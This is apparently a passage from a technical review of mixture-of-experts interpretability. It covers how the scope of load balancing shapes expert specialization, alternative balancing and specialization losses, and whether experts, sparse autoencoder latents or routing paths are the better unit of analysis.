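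Wider balancing improved every model. The gain could have come from less noise in $f_i$, since it was estimated on more tokens, or from including more kinds of text. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues computed $f_i$ on a random sample of tokens from the whole global batch, with the sample the size of a micro-batch. In the first setting of the table, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost as good as full global balancing, so the variety of text accounts for nearly all of the gain.

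Weakening the penalty did not match the benefit of global balancing. With micro-batch balancing, cutting $\alpha$ to an eighth lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. Switching to global balancing partway through training helped, but less than using it from the start, even when the switch came a tenth of the way in. This suggests that the way routers divide tokens among experts becomes fixed early in training.

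Experts also specialized more by domain. With micro-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15 percent of the tokens from code or mathematics, while with global balancing, many experts ran on more than 20 percent of mathematical tokens. Three sets of Chinese text (instructions, law and literature) shared many of their most-used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code.

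Qiu and colleagues call this specialization interpretable, but they acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on how often experts run in each domain. Chinese law and Chinese literature share thousands of characters that code seldom uses, so vocabulary alone could produce the overlap. The experiment shows that the experts came to differ more by domain, but not whether a person could name what any of them does. Answering that would require labeling the experts and testing the labels on new text.

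Micro-batch balancing doesn't rule out domain experts altogether, because the balancing loss is a penalty that the prediction loss can outweigh. OLMoE balanced its load within micro-batches, according to *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), yet one of its experts ran on nearly all arXiv tokens.

The difference in balancing scope also makes existing models harder to compare. Xu and colleagues report that OpenMoE balanced within micro-batches, while Qwen3 balances over the global batch. Herbst and colleagues found the clearest single-concept neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and attributed them to the model's sparse routing. Some of Qwen3's lead over OLMoE could instead come from how the two models balanced their experts.

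### Measuring the trade-off with eight languages

Ordinary text has no correct assignment of tokens to experts, so it is hard to tell how much specialization a model has missed. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a setting with a reference answer. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. The models had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. The score for specialization was

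$$\text{routing purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\text{largest share of expert } i\text{'s tokens from one language}\big)$$

An expert whose tokens are 80 percent Thai and 20 percent Hindi contributes 0.8 to the purity score. If routing ignored language, the score would be about 0.125. It excludes digits, punctuation and other tokens that a classifier could not confidently assign to a language.

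Falke and colleagues trained 98 models that differed in the method, strength and scope of balancing. When they balanced one sequence at a time, specialization and even use of the experts traded off almost one for one. When they balanced across more sequences, the models achieved more of both. The method mattered much less than the scope. Some training systems also limit how many tokens each expert can process and skip the excess. Strict limits of this kind prevented specialization even when balancing covered many sequences.

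They also trained a model whose router had to send language-specific tokens to that language's four experts. Applying this rule to every token worked badly, but applying it to about half of them, the ones most specific to a language, gave a lower loss than any learned router. Assigning experts to categories that people recognize can therefore improve prediction, at least when the categories are as distinct as writing systems.

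The larger test used models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower loss than balancing over 16 or 4, though all three models used their experts about equally evenly. The gains were largest on specialized text such as scientific papers. Falke and colleagues infer that specialization improved, but they had no reference answer against which to measure the experts' purity. High purity would also be weak evidence of monosemantic experts, because a label like "Thai" covers everything written in Thai.

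### Directions that every token shares

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who explain routing by the geometry of hidden states, offer a theory of why narrow balancing has this effect. They write the vector of token $t$ as

$$x_t = \mu + \xi_t$$

where $\mu$ is a part that all tokens share and the differences $\xi_t$ average to zero. The router matrix $R$ then gives the scores $R\mu + R\xi_t$. If $R\mu = (2, 0, 0)$ in a layer with three experts, every token gets two extra points for expert 1, which pushes the load out of balance. If $R\mu = (2, 2, 2)$, the shared part has no effect, because adding the same number to all scores changes neither the ranking nor the weights.

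Their proposition is that a router close to the minimum of the balancing loss must be in the second situation. The proof uses a simplified loss, the squared distance between the average router probabilities and an even split:

$$L = \left\lVert \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(R x_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. When all scores are close to zero, softmax is almost linear:

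$$\text{softmax}(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{N}(z - \bar z\,\mathbf{1})$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the entries of $z$. Averaging over tokens removes the $\xi_t$ terms, which leaves

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \left\lVert R\mu - \overline{R\mu}\,\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

This is close to zero only if $\mu$ adds nearly the same amount to every expert's score.

The result is harmless for interpretation if the batch is varied, since a direction that all text shares carries no information about what a particular token means. But if a batch contains only a Python file, $\mu$ includes the direction for Python, and the loss pushes the router to ignore it. The next batch may push the router to ignore the direction for legal language. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that these constant changes keep the router from finding informative directions, which would explain the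 results of Qiu and colleagues.

The proof covers only the balancing loss and leaves out the prediction loss and the choice of the top $k$ experts, both part of real training. It also assumes small scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore expect real routers to weaken shared directions rather than ignore them.

They looked for signs that routers in trained models suppress the main direction shared by tokens' hidden states. In gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers. After layer 11, however, the router's outputs do not become much more alike, and its matrix responds only weakly to that shared direction. Trinity-Mini-Base, which uses no balancing loss, shows no sign of this suppression.

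The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models also used different optimizers (AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and Muon for Trinity-Mini-Base). In Trinity-Mini-Base, the hidden states do not grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. A second pair of models, which share an architecture, has the same problem. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, trained with AdamW and the loss, shows suppression, while Moonlight, trained with Muon and without the loss, does not. Training one architecture with one optimizer, with and without the loss, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimizer.

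### Unlike inputs in the same expert

Lasy and colleagues also see narrow balancing as a reason to expect experts that serve several unrelated domains. If a batch covers only a few subjects and the loss spreads its tokens over all the experts, tokens on one subject must go to many experts. Over many batches, each expert also receives tokens from many subjects. In the example of the Python file and the contract, every expert receives 512 tokens from each.

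The argument holds for specialization by subject, but an expert that processes text from many subjects can still have one clear function, like the bracket expert that Herbst and colleagues found in OLMoE.

Lasy and colleagues also cite the wrong batch size to support their premise. OLMoE computed its balancing loss over each micro-batch, but they cite the full batch of four million tokens, noting that it is a tiny fraction of the training data. Even that batch holds about a thousand sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is enough to cover many subjects. The batch size for gpt-oss-20b is unreported. A direct test would count the semantic clusters per expert in two models that differ only in balancing scope, such as the pairs that Qiu and colleagues trained.

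### Balancing with a bias

One alternative drops the loss and gives each expert a bias $b_i$, which the router adds to the expert's score when it selects the top $k$. After each batch, training updates the bias by a fixed step $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\text{sign}(\bar n - n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar n$ is the average over experts. Overloaded experts become a little harder to select and underloaded ones a little easier. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use this method. It may be another reason why Trinity-Mini-Base shows no suppression, since a shared direction adds a constant to each expert's score, and a bias can cancel that constant without changing the router's matrix.

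The bias avoids a penalty that competes with the prediction loss, but its results still depend on how many sequences the counts come from. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, it gave a perplexity of 8.521 with counts from 4 sequences and 8.080 with counts from 512. Both figures are slightly worse than those for the standard balancing loss over the same number of sequences. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) also found lower benchmark scores with the bias. Their 10.3-billion-parameter models averaged 64.3 percent with the bias and 66.3 percent with the standard loss.

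There is some evidence that the bias preserves more specialization. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measures the mutual information between a token's domain $D$ and the expert $E$ that the router selects:

$$I(D; E) = H(D) - H(D \mid E)$$

$H(D)$ is the uncertainty about the domain, and $H(D \mid E)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the expert is known. Their difference is the information the expert gives about the domain, which is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions. On text from seven domains, a stronger balancing loss removed more of this information. Even at a strength of $\alpha = 0.4$, the loss balanced the experts less evenly than bias-based methods and retained less information. Falke and colleagues had found little difference between methods at equal scope, so the size of the bias-based methods' advantage probably depends on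 the setting.

Mutual information measures how different the experts are, and it can be high even when each expert handles more than one domain. Suppose the seven domains are equally common and each expert receives half its tokens from one domain and half from another, such as medicine and code. Knowing which expert received a token then leaves one bit of uncertainty about its domain, out of $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, so the mutual information is 64 percent of its maximum even though every expert handles two domains.

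### Pushing experts apart

Other methods keep the balancing loss and add terms that reward specialization. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, experts can be both strongly specialized and perfectly balanced. Like the toy construction with one expert per combination of features, this proof shows that a solution exists, but training may not find it.

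Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, add two losses. The orthogonality loss compares the outputs of experts that run on the same token. For outputs $e_j$ and $e_k$, it penalizes the part of $e_j$ that lies along $e_k$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{e_j \cdot e_k}{e_k \cdot e_k + \epsilon}\, e_k \right\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $e_j = (2, 1)$ and $e_k = (1, 0)$, the penalty is about 4, and if $e_j = (0, 1)$ it is zero. The variance loss rewards the router for giving each expert high weights on some tokens and low weights on others.

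Guo and colleagues applied these losses while fine-tuning three existing models on 6,000 examples per benchmark. Their method had the best score in more than 85 percent of 33 comparisons. It also reduced a measure of overlap between experts by up to 45 percent without worsening the load balance, and the tokens assigned to different experts formed more distinct clusters.

None of this shows that the experts became easier to interpret. The orthogonality loss compares the outputs of two experts on the same token, but monosemanticity depends on what a single expert does across many tokens. Two experts could produce orthogonal outputs on every token and still each have several unrelated roles. The token clusters are more relevant to interpretability, since a tight cluster might correspond to one concept, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether people or language models could describe the clusters.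 They also only fine-tuned already trained models, so the effect of the losses during full training is unclear.

Expert divergence learning brings in human categories directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, label each training text with a domain, average the router's probabilities over each domain, and reward differences between these averages:

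$$L_{\text{divergence}} = \text{average over pairs } (a, b) \text{ of } -\log D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\bar p_a, \bar p_b)$$

Here $\bar p_a$ is the average distribution over experts for domain $a$, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Herbst and colleagues used to compare vocabularies. The logarithm makes the penalty steepest for domains that use nearly the same experts. Li and colleagues show that the total variety in routing is the sum of the variety between and within domains. Load balancing encourages total variety, and the new loss shifts more of it to variety between domains.

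The models had up to 15 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, using either three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics) or 49 finer topics. The largest model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 36.3 with three labels and to 36.7 with 49. A test of specialization shuffled the rows of one layer's router, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. This generally raised perplexity more than it did in the standard model, especially at the layers where the standard model was already most sensitive, so the experts had become less interchangeable. Heatmaps also showed less overlap between the experts used for English, Chinese and mathematical text.

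Shuffling would do just as much damage if each expert had several unrelated jobs, as long as those jobs differed from expert to expert. The labels do tie routing to topics that people recognize, which the losses of Guo and colleagues do not. But giving each of the 49 topics its own eight experts would require 392 experts, and the largest model has 96 per layer. Topics therefore have to share experts, and nothing in the loss favors sharing between related topics.

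### Grouping experts by document

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO without labels. Their method relies on the assumption that the tokens of a document usually belong to the same domain. For each training document, the router averages each expert's probability over all tokens and forms a pool from the experts with the highest averages. It then selects each token's experts from that pool. The pool's size varies at random during training, between the number of experts each token uses and the total number of experts.

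This rule does the opposite of micro-batch balancing, which spreads a document over all the experts. Combining the two made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore balance the load over many documents, so that each document uses few experts while the whole batch uses all of them.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, one billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than an ordinary MoE trained on the same data (42.8 against 42.4) and slightly lower on four other tests. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, EMO's accuracy fell by about one percentage point and the ordinary model's by about ten.

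To show what the routing followed, tokens from 12,000 documents were grouped into 32 clusters by their router probabilities, and an AI system wrote a short description of each cluster. The ordinary model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", while EMO's included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections. Both models, unlike OLMoE, balanced their load over more than a micro-batch. Wider balancing therefore allows topic experts to form but doesn't ensure that routing will follow topics.

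Both sets of descriptions are readable. "Prepositions" is at least as clear a label as "health", so EMO mainly changed which kind of meaning the routing follows. The clusters also reflect patterns across many experts, and the accuracy test removed experts in large groups, so a group devoted to health could consist of experts that each mix symptoms, drug names and insurance terms.

Wang, Bhagia and Min released both EMO and the ordinary model, so the two can be compared directly. Researchers could label single experts in each model, using the methods of Herbst and colleagues and of Lasy and colleagues, and compare how well the labels predict expert activity on new text. The negative examples would need to come from the same documents as the positive ones. Otherwise, a label that only named a document's topic could score well without describing what distinguishes one expert from the others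 in its pool.

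## Should analysts read experts, paths or autoencoder latents?

Labeling single experts is useful only if the expert is a sensible unit to label. An analyst could instead read the latents of a sparse autoencoder, as researchers often do in dense models, or follow a token's path through the experts from layer to layer. Herbst and colleagues argue for reading experts, while Ye and colleagues argue that the path is the natural unit.

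These units differ greatly in number. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts and runs four of them per token, which allows $\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$ different sets of four. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), an online catalog, lists sparse autoencoders for the same model that have 131,072 latents per layer. An analyst who follows only the top-scoring expert through nine layers has $32^9$ possible paths to consider, or about 35 trillion.

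| Unit | Number in gpt-oss-20b | Extra training | What it leaves out | How to remove one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 32 per layer | None | Nothing the layer computes | Set its router weight to zero |
| SAE latent | 131,072 per layer | One SAE per layer | 4 to 23 percent of the variance | Subtract its direction from the activations |
| Top-1 path, nine layers | About 35 trillion | None | Three of the four running experts in each layer | No direct way |

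### Experts come with the model

Experts are parts of the model, so reading them adds no reconstruction error. Setting an expert's router weight to zero removes exactly what it would have added to the layer's output. Two teams that study the same model also get the same experts, even if they label them differently.

Herbst and colleagues also want to avoid the compute needed to train SAEs, but small models need only a modest amount. Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for four layers of OLMoE in about two hours on one GPU. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used larger dictionaries and more data, and each SAE took about 12 hours. At that rate, training one SAE for each layer of a 24-layer model would take 12 days on one GPU. Experts and latents differ more in how much labeling they require. gpt-oss-20b has 768 experts across its 24 layers, while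 a dictionary of 131,072 latents at every layer would produce about 3.1 million latents to describe.

The drawback is that 32 labels per layer cannot separate many concepts. Zhuo and colleagues found that experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B dominated about 9,000 latents each on average. Deleting an expert is exact, but if that expert handles both bruises and diodes, the model gets worse at both.

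### Latents are finer but incomplete

A dictionary can have separate latents for bruises and diodes. Latents are also well suited, in principle, to analyzing the router, because it is a linear map and so can use only information that lies along directions in the residual stream, which is the kind SAEs extract.

Lasy and colleagues predicted routing in gpt-oss-20b with an F1 score of 0.73 using 128 active latents per token, compared with 0.59 using the 128 largest entries of the residual stream. Latents were better predictors at four of the five layers tested. The exception was layer 16, where latents scored 0.44 and residual stream entries scored 0.56. The SAE's reconstruction was also worst at that layer, missing 19 percent of the variance, which may include some of what the router uses.

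Missing variance also harms the model if it has to run on the reconstruction. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reports the fraction of loss recovered, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for replacing the activations with zeros. A standard SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.991. Even at that score, if zeros would raise the loss from 3 to 10, the reconstruction would raise it to 3.06, which means about 6 percent more perplexity. SAEs on the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 scored only 0.85 to 0.89, but these fractions are hard to compare with those for the residual stream, because zeroing a single layer's output does much less damage than zeroing the whole stream.

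Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this loss, but then part of the model's computation has no label.

### Do two autoencoders find the same latents?

The analyst chooses how many latents a dictionary has, and that number changes what each latent means. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three more specific latents in a larger dictionary. Neither dictionary is obviously the correct list of the model's concepts.

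Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, once by the directions that activate them and once by the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

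| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU SAE | Shared latents, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction with far less data was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the same latents would appear in another run. Without the similarity threshold, more than 80 percent of latents had an agreed partner at 50 million tokens, but partners can have different meanings. In one moderately similar pair, one latent was for medical topics such as cancer and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

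Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Independent runs might agree even less. Ghosh and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents. A later, more reassuring study that they cite found that the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and lay in subspaces that did recur.

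Analysts can check a claim such as "this model has a latent for insults" by training a second SAE and looking for the latent there. Claims about experts don't need this check, because the experts are fixed.

### Trained latents against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They built SAEs in which either the directions that latents write or the directions that activate them stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. These were the scores:

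| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The result does not show that trained latents are meaningless, because the baselines still learn a good deal. In the least restrictive baseline, the direction each latent writes must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so training can put up to 36 percent of its squared length outside the starting direction. Even when these directions are fixed, training still determines which tokens activate each latent.

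They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When feature frequencies varied realistically, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. The SAEs for gpt-oss-20b are BatchTopK, one of those three. Real models may be easier, though. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-20b, so the artificial features interfered with one another more.

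Some of the tests are also unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from the standard SAE benchmark. Two of them delete latents tied to a concept and check that only that concept is affected. With 500 latents deleted, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Automated interpretability was more stable. For one widely used SAE, Chanin estimated that a gap of 0.016 between two single scores was larger than the noise, so the gap of 0.03 in the table is probably real, though small.

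SAEs have had mixed results on practical tasks. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs helped researchers form hypotheses about a model, and others in which SAEs were not the best way to detect a concept chosen in advance. This is a reason to use latents to explore a model and to prefer simpler classifiers once the analyst knows what to look for.

### What the router can and cannot read

Ye and colleagues avoid training a dictionary by using the router's own weights. The router computes its scores as $s = Rh$, where $h$ is the token's vector and $R$ has one row per expert. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, gives a matrix $V$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the rows of $R$. The vector then splits into two parts:

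$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}$$

Because $R h^{\text{blind}} = 0$, only the first part, called router-visible, affects which experts run. In the earlier example, where the router's rows are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, the vector $(2, 1, 50)$ has the visible part $(2, 1, 0)$ and the blind part $(0, 0, 50)$. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part lies in a subspace with at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions.

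Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". They trained probes to predict a token's top-scoring expert from each part, using about two million tokens and six models. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the vector | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 99% | 35% |
| Blind | 67% | 65% to 75% |

Ye and colleagues infer that control changes from layer to layer while content accumulates, and that experts turn the content at one layer into the control signal for the next. Language, token identity and position in the text were mostly in the part the router does not read, especially in the middle layers. The 2 percent of dimensions with the largest values predicted the top expert with about 30 to 80 percent accuracy, compared with 1 to 6 percent for a random 2 percent. They conclude that each routing decision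 is coarse, and that fine distinctions come from combining decisions that sort tokens in different ways.

The split is exact, but the probes only partly support this account. Ye and colleagues describe 35 percent accuracy as almost no information about the next layer, but random guessing among 32 to 128 equally used experts would be right only 1 to 3 percent of the time. The blind part also has an advantage because it is larger. In gpt-oss-20b it has at least 2,848 dimensions, so it contains nearly everything the next router could read, even if the experts in between change nothing. Probing 32 random dimensions of the blind part would be a fairer comparison.

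The evidence that control changes between layers has a similar weakness. The visible parts of neighboring layers had a lower cosine similarity than the blind parts, at roughly 0.75 to 0.90 for the blind parts. But each router has its own small visible subspace, and vectors from two such subspaces will usually point in different directions. Two blind subspaces overlap almost completely, so a slowly changing vector will have similar blind parts.

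### Tokens that share a path

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon's path through the experts depends on its context. Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths through all 48 layers for colons in Python type annotations, before lists or explanations, and in times such as 09:30. The paths were visibly different for the three uses. This agrees with Ternovtsii and Bilak's example of "bank", where "river bank" and "central bank" shared only a few experts, and those mostly promoted determiners and other function words.

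For their main analysis, Ye and colleagues recorded top-1 paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish *grasa* (fat), and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. The words in each group are related by meaning rather than word form, and Ye and colleagues describe these groups as representative of thousands of others.

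The quantitative test used a substitute for exact paths. In each of the nine layers, a clustering algorithm sorted the tokens into 32 clusters, to match the number of experts. Tokens that fell into the same cluster at every layer formed a group. Ye and colleagues did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole vector, sampled 100 groups of each kind, and used automated scoring to screen out uninterpretable ones:

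| Groups formed from | Passed the screen | Distinct tokens among ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | At least 95% | 4.3 |
| Whole vector | At least 95% | 1.4 |
| Blind part | At least 95% | 1.1 |

All three kinds passed at about the same rate, so the screen doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that control clusters are "substantially more monosemantic". They do differ in lexical variety. A group from the blind part is usually one token repeated, which is easy to interpret but uninformative, while a group from the visible part contains different words with a similar role. This difference is useful evidence about what kind of meaning the visible part captures, but not about how pure the groups are.

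### How much of the purity comes from fineness?

There are 35 trillion possible paths and 10 million tokens, or about 3.5 million paths per token. Dividing text finely enough produces pure groups whatever the division is based on, because a path with only one token cannot mix two concepts.

Measurements on another model suggest that this matters in practice. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, followed 7.18 million tokens through an ordinary MoE model with 24 layers of 16 experts and found 6.26 million distinct top-1 paths. At least 85 percent of those paths, or about 5.3 million, must have had only one token, because the share is lowest when every other path has exactly two. Ye and colleagues followed nine layers instead of 24, which should leave more tokens per path, but they give no comparable count.

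Gu and colleagues instead stress that tokens use a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, but this would be true even with random routing, because 7.18 million tokens can take at most 7.18 million paths. Their examples of well-used paths are better evidence for structure. Some paths received mostly punctuation, and others received mostly people's names, verbs such as "said", or expressions of time. These examples necessarily come from the minority of paths with many tokens.

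They also renumbered the experts so that those with similar tokens had the same number across layers, and found that 62 percent of tokens then kept the same top expert from one layer to the next. This fits poorly with the idea that each layer sorts tokens along a new axis, although the model was much smaller than the ones Ye and colleagues studied.

A control with random routers would show how much the learned routing contributes. Researchers could take the same activations from gpt-oss-20b and give each layer a random matrix of 32 rows, adjusted so that each row scores highest for as many tokens as the corresponding real expert. Random routers would still group similar vectors, as every linear router does. Researchers could then test whether real paths are easier to interpret, or contain more varied words, than random paths with the same number of tokens. To check whether following several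 layers adds anything, they could also compare the real paths with groups of the same sizes made from a single layer's vectors.

The labels should also predict new cases. A language model could describe a path from half of its tokens, then try to pick out the other half from among tokens whose paths differ at just one layer. If the description fits the tokens from those other paths equally well, the path is more specific than the concept, and many paths share one meaning. The researchers would also have to report what share of all tokens is on paths with enough examples to label.

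Even a path that passed these tests would be hard to use for interventions. A path is a record of which experts a token used, so an analyst cannot delete it without affecting every other token that uses the same experts. Ye and colleagues suggest changing the visible part to steer routing without corrupting content, but leave open whether this would work. The visible part is also an input to the experts, so changing it would alter what they process as well as which ones are selected.

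Reducing the number of paths could make them more practical to read. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which each block of four layers shares one router, and identified its most frequent paths after 1.25 percent of training. They continued training with routing restricted to those paths. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 46.2 percent with 10 paths, 48.2 with 100 and 48.9 with 500, compared with 48.7 without a restriction. An analyst could label 500 paths, but each would carry an average of more than 14,000 of the 7.18 million tokens. Paths that broad might be as polysemantic as experts, which Gu and colleagues did not test.

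### Combining experts and latents

For now, experts are the better unit for measuring or removing part of the computation, and latents are better for finding specific concepts, provided the latents reappear in a second dictionary. Several methods combine the two.

Switch SAEs, which Mudide and colleagues introduced, use experts to make the dictionary cheaper. Here the experts belong to the SAE, and the model under study can be dense. Each expert is a small SAE, and a router sends every activation vector $x$ to the one with the highest probability, $p_i$:

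$$\hat{x} = p_i\, E_i(x - b) + b$$

where $b$ is a learned offset. With 24,576 latents divided among 16 experts, each vector has to pass through only 1,536 of them. In tests on GPT-2, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of ordinary ones with about a tenth of the training compute. With the same total number of latents they did slightly worse on the residual stream and clearly worse on attention and feed-forward outputs.

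The likely reason is duplication. If a concept occurs in text that goes to different experts, each of those experts needs its own latent for it, just as every feature in Chaudhari and colleagues' toy construction had to appear in 19 experts. Between 5 and 10 percent of the latents in Switch SAEs had a near copy, compared with almost none in an ordinary SAE. In automated tests, the latents were about as interpretable as usual, but duplicates make editing harder because removing a concept means finding every copy. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the problem to weak specialization among the experts. Its design runs at least two experts per vector and keeps the most active latents across all of them.

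Other hybrids use latents to study a model's own experts. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, trained SAEs on DeepSeek-R1 to clarify what produces its routing patterns. RouterInterp describes each expert through the latents that lead the router to choose it, and Zhuo and colleagues divide each latent's activation among the experts. These methods use latents to describe the experts, which are fixed parts of the model that an analyst can remove.

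The descriptions still depend on the SAE's dictionary. If RouterInterp used a second SAE, trained from a different random start, and described the same expert in terms of spices instead of diodes, the first description would be a poor guide to the expert. Lasy and colleagues compared two levels of sparsity for gpt-oss-20b and got similar average scores, 0.495 and 0.492. Different descriptions can get similar scores, so the next step would be to compare the descriptions expert by expert.

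## Does expert-level interpretability survive at scale?

Most of the expert descriptions discussed so far come from models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, while the largest open MoE models have more than a trillion. This table lists the largest model on which researchers tested each kind of claim. The token counts for ordinary models come from their developers.

| Claim | Largest model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per layer | Training tokens |
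|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts designed to be readable have recognizable topics | Monet | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion | 262,144 | 100 billion |
| Tokens that share a path share a meaning | gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 4 billion | 32 | undisclosed |
| A short label describes a whole expert | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 128 | 36 trillion |
| One neuron in an expert can detect a concept | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | undisclosed |
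| The signal a router reads changes between layers | GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 12 billion | 128 | over 20 trillion |
| Routing depends on what a word means | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 14.8 trillion |

Monet's total and active parameter counts are equal because it computes every half-expert for every token. Some purpose-built models are larger, such as EMO with 14 billion parameters, but their designers tested whether groups of experts correspond to topics, not whether single experts are interpretable.

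Ye and colleagues studied models with up to 106 billion parameters, but the groups of related words in their path analysis come from the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They used the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, only to study what information routers use, and its results differed somewhat from those of the other models. The 2 percent of residual stream dimensions with the largest values predicted GLM-4.5-Air's top expert with 31 to 41 percent accuracy, compared with 47 to 61 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also runs 8 of 128 experts. Routing in the larger model may therefore depend on more of the residual stream, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

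### Word senses in DeepSeek-R1

The test on DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the table, comes from *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. Olson and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In some pairs the word has the same sense, and in others it doesn't. They asked each model to define the word in its context and counted how many experts the two cases had in common. If a layer runs $k$ of $N$ experts and the two sets share $o$ of them, the score is

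$$\text{overlap} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

The term $k^2/N$ is the overlap expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 experts, so two random sets share 0.25 experts on average. If two uses of a word share five experts, the score is $4.75/7.75 \approx 0.61$.

In all six models tested, expert overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences. A second test kept the sentence and changed the word. For example, replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserves the meaning of "My last show was glorious", but replacing it with "notable" does not. In all six models, substitutes that preserved the meaning shared more experts with the original word than substitutes that changed it.

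The effects were statistically clear but small, a few hundredths on the overlap scale. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would be less than half an expert out of eight. Differences were largest in the middle layers and generally grew with model size, although Llama-4-Scout showed a strong effect for its size (109 billion parameters). Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they had few models to compare and that training methods may also matter.

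The first test is good evidence that large models do not route by token identity alone. It is weaker evidence that they route by word sense, because two sentences that use "bank" in the financial sense probably also have more similar contexts than a financial sentence and one about a river. Neither test shows whether an expert has a single meaning, because an expert for both finance and jazz could run on both financial uses of "bank" and so raise the overlap score.

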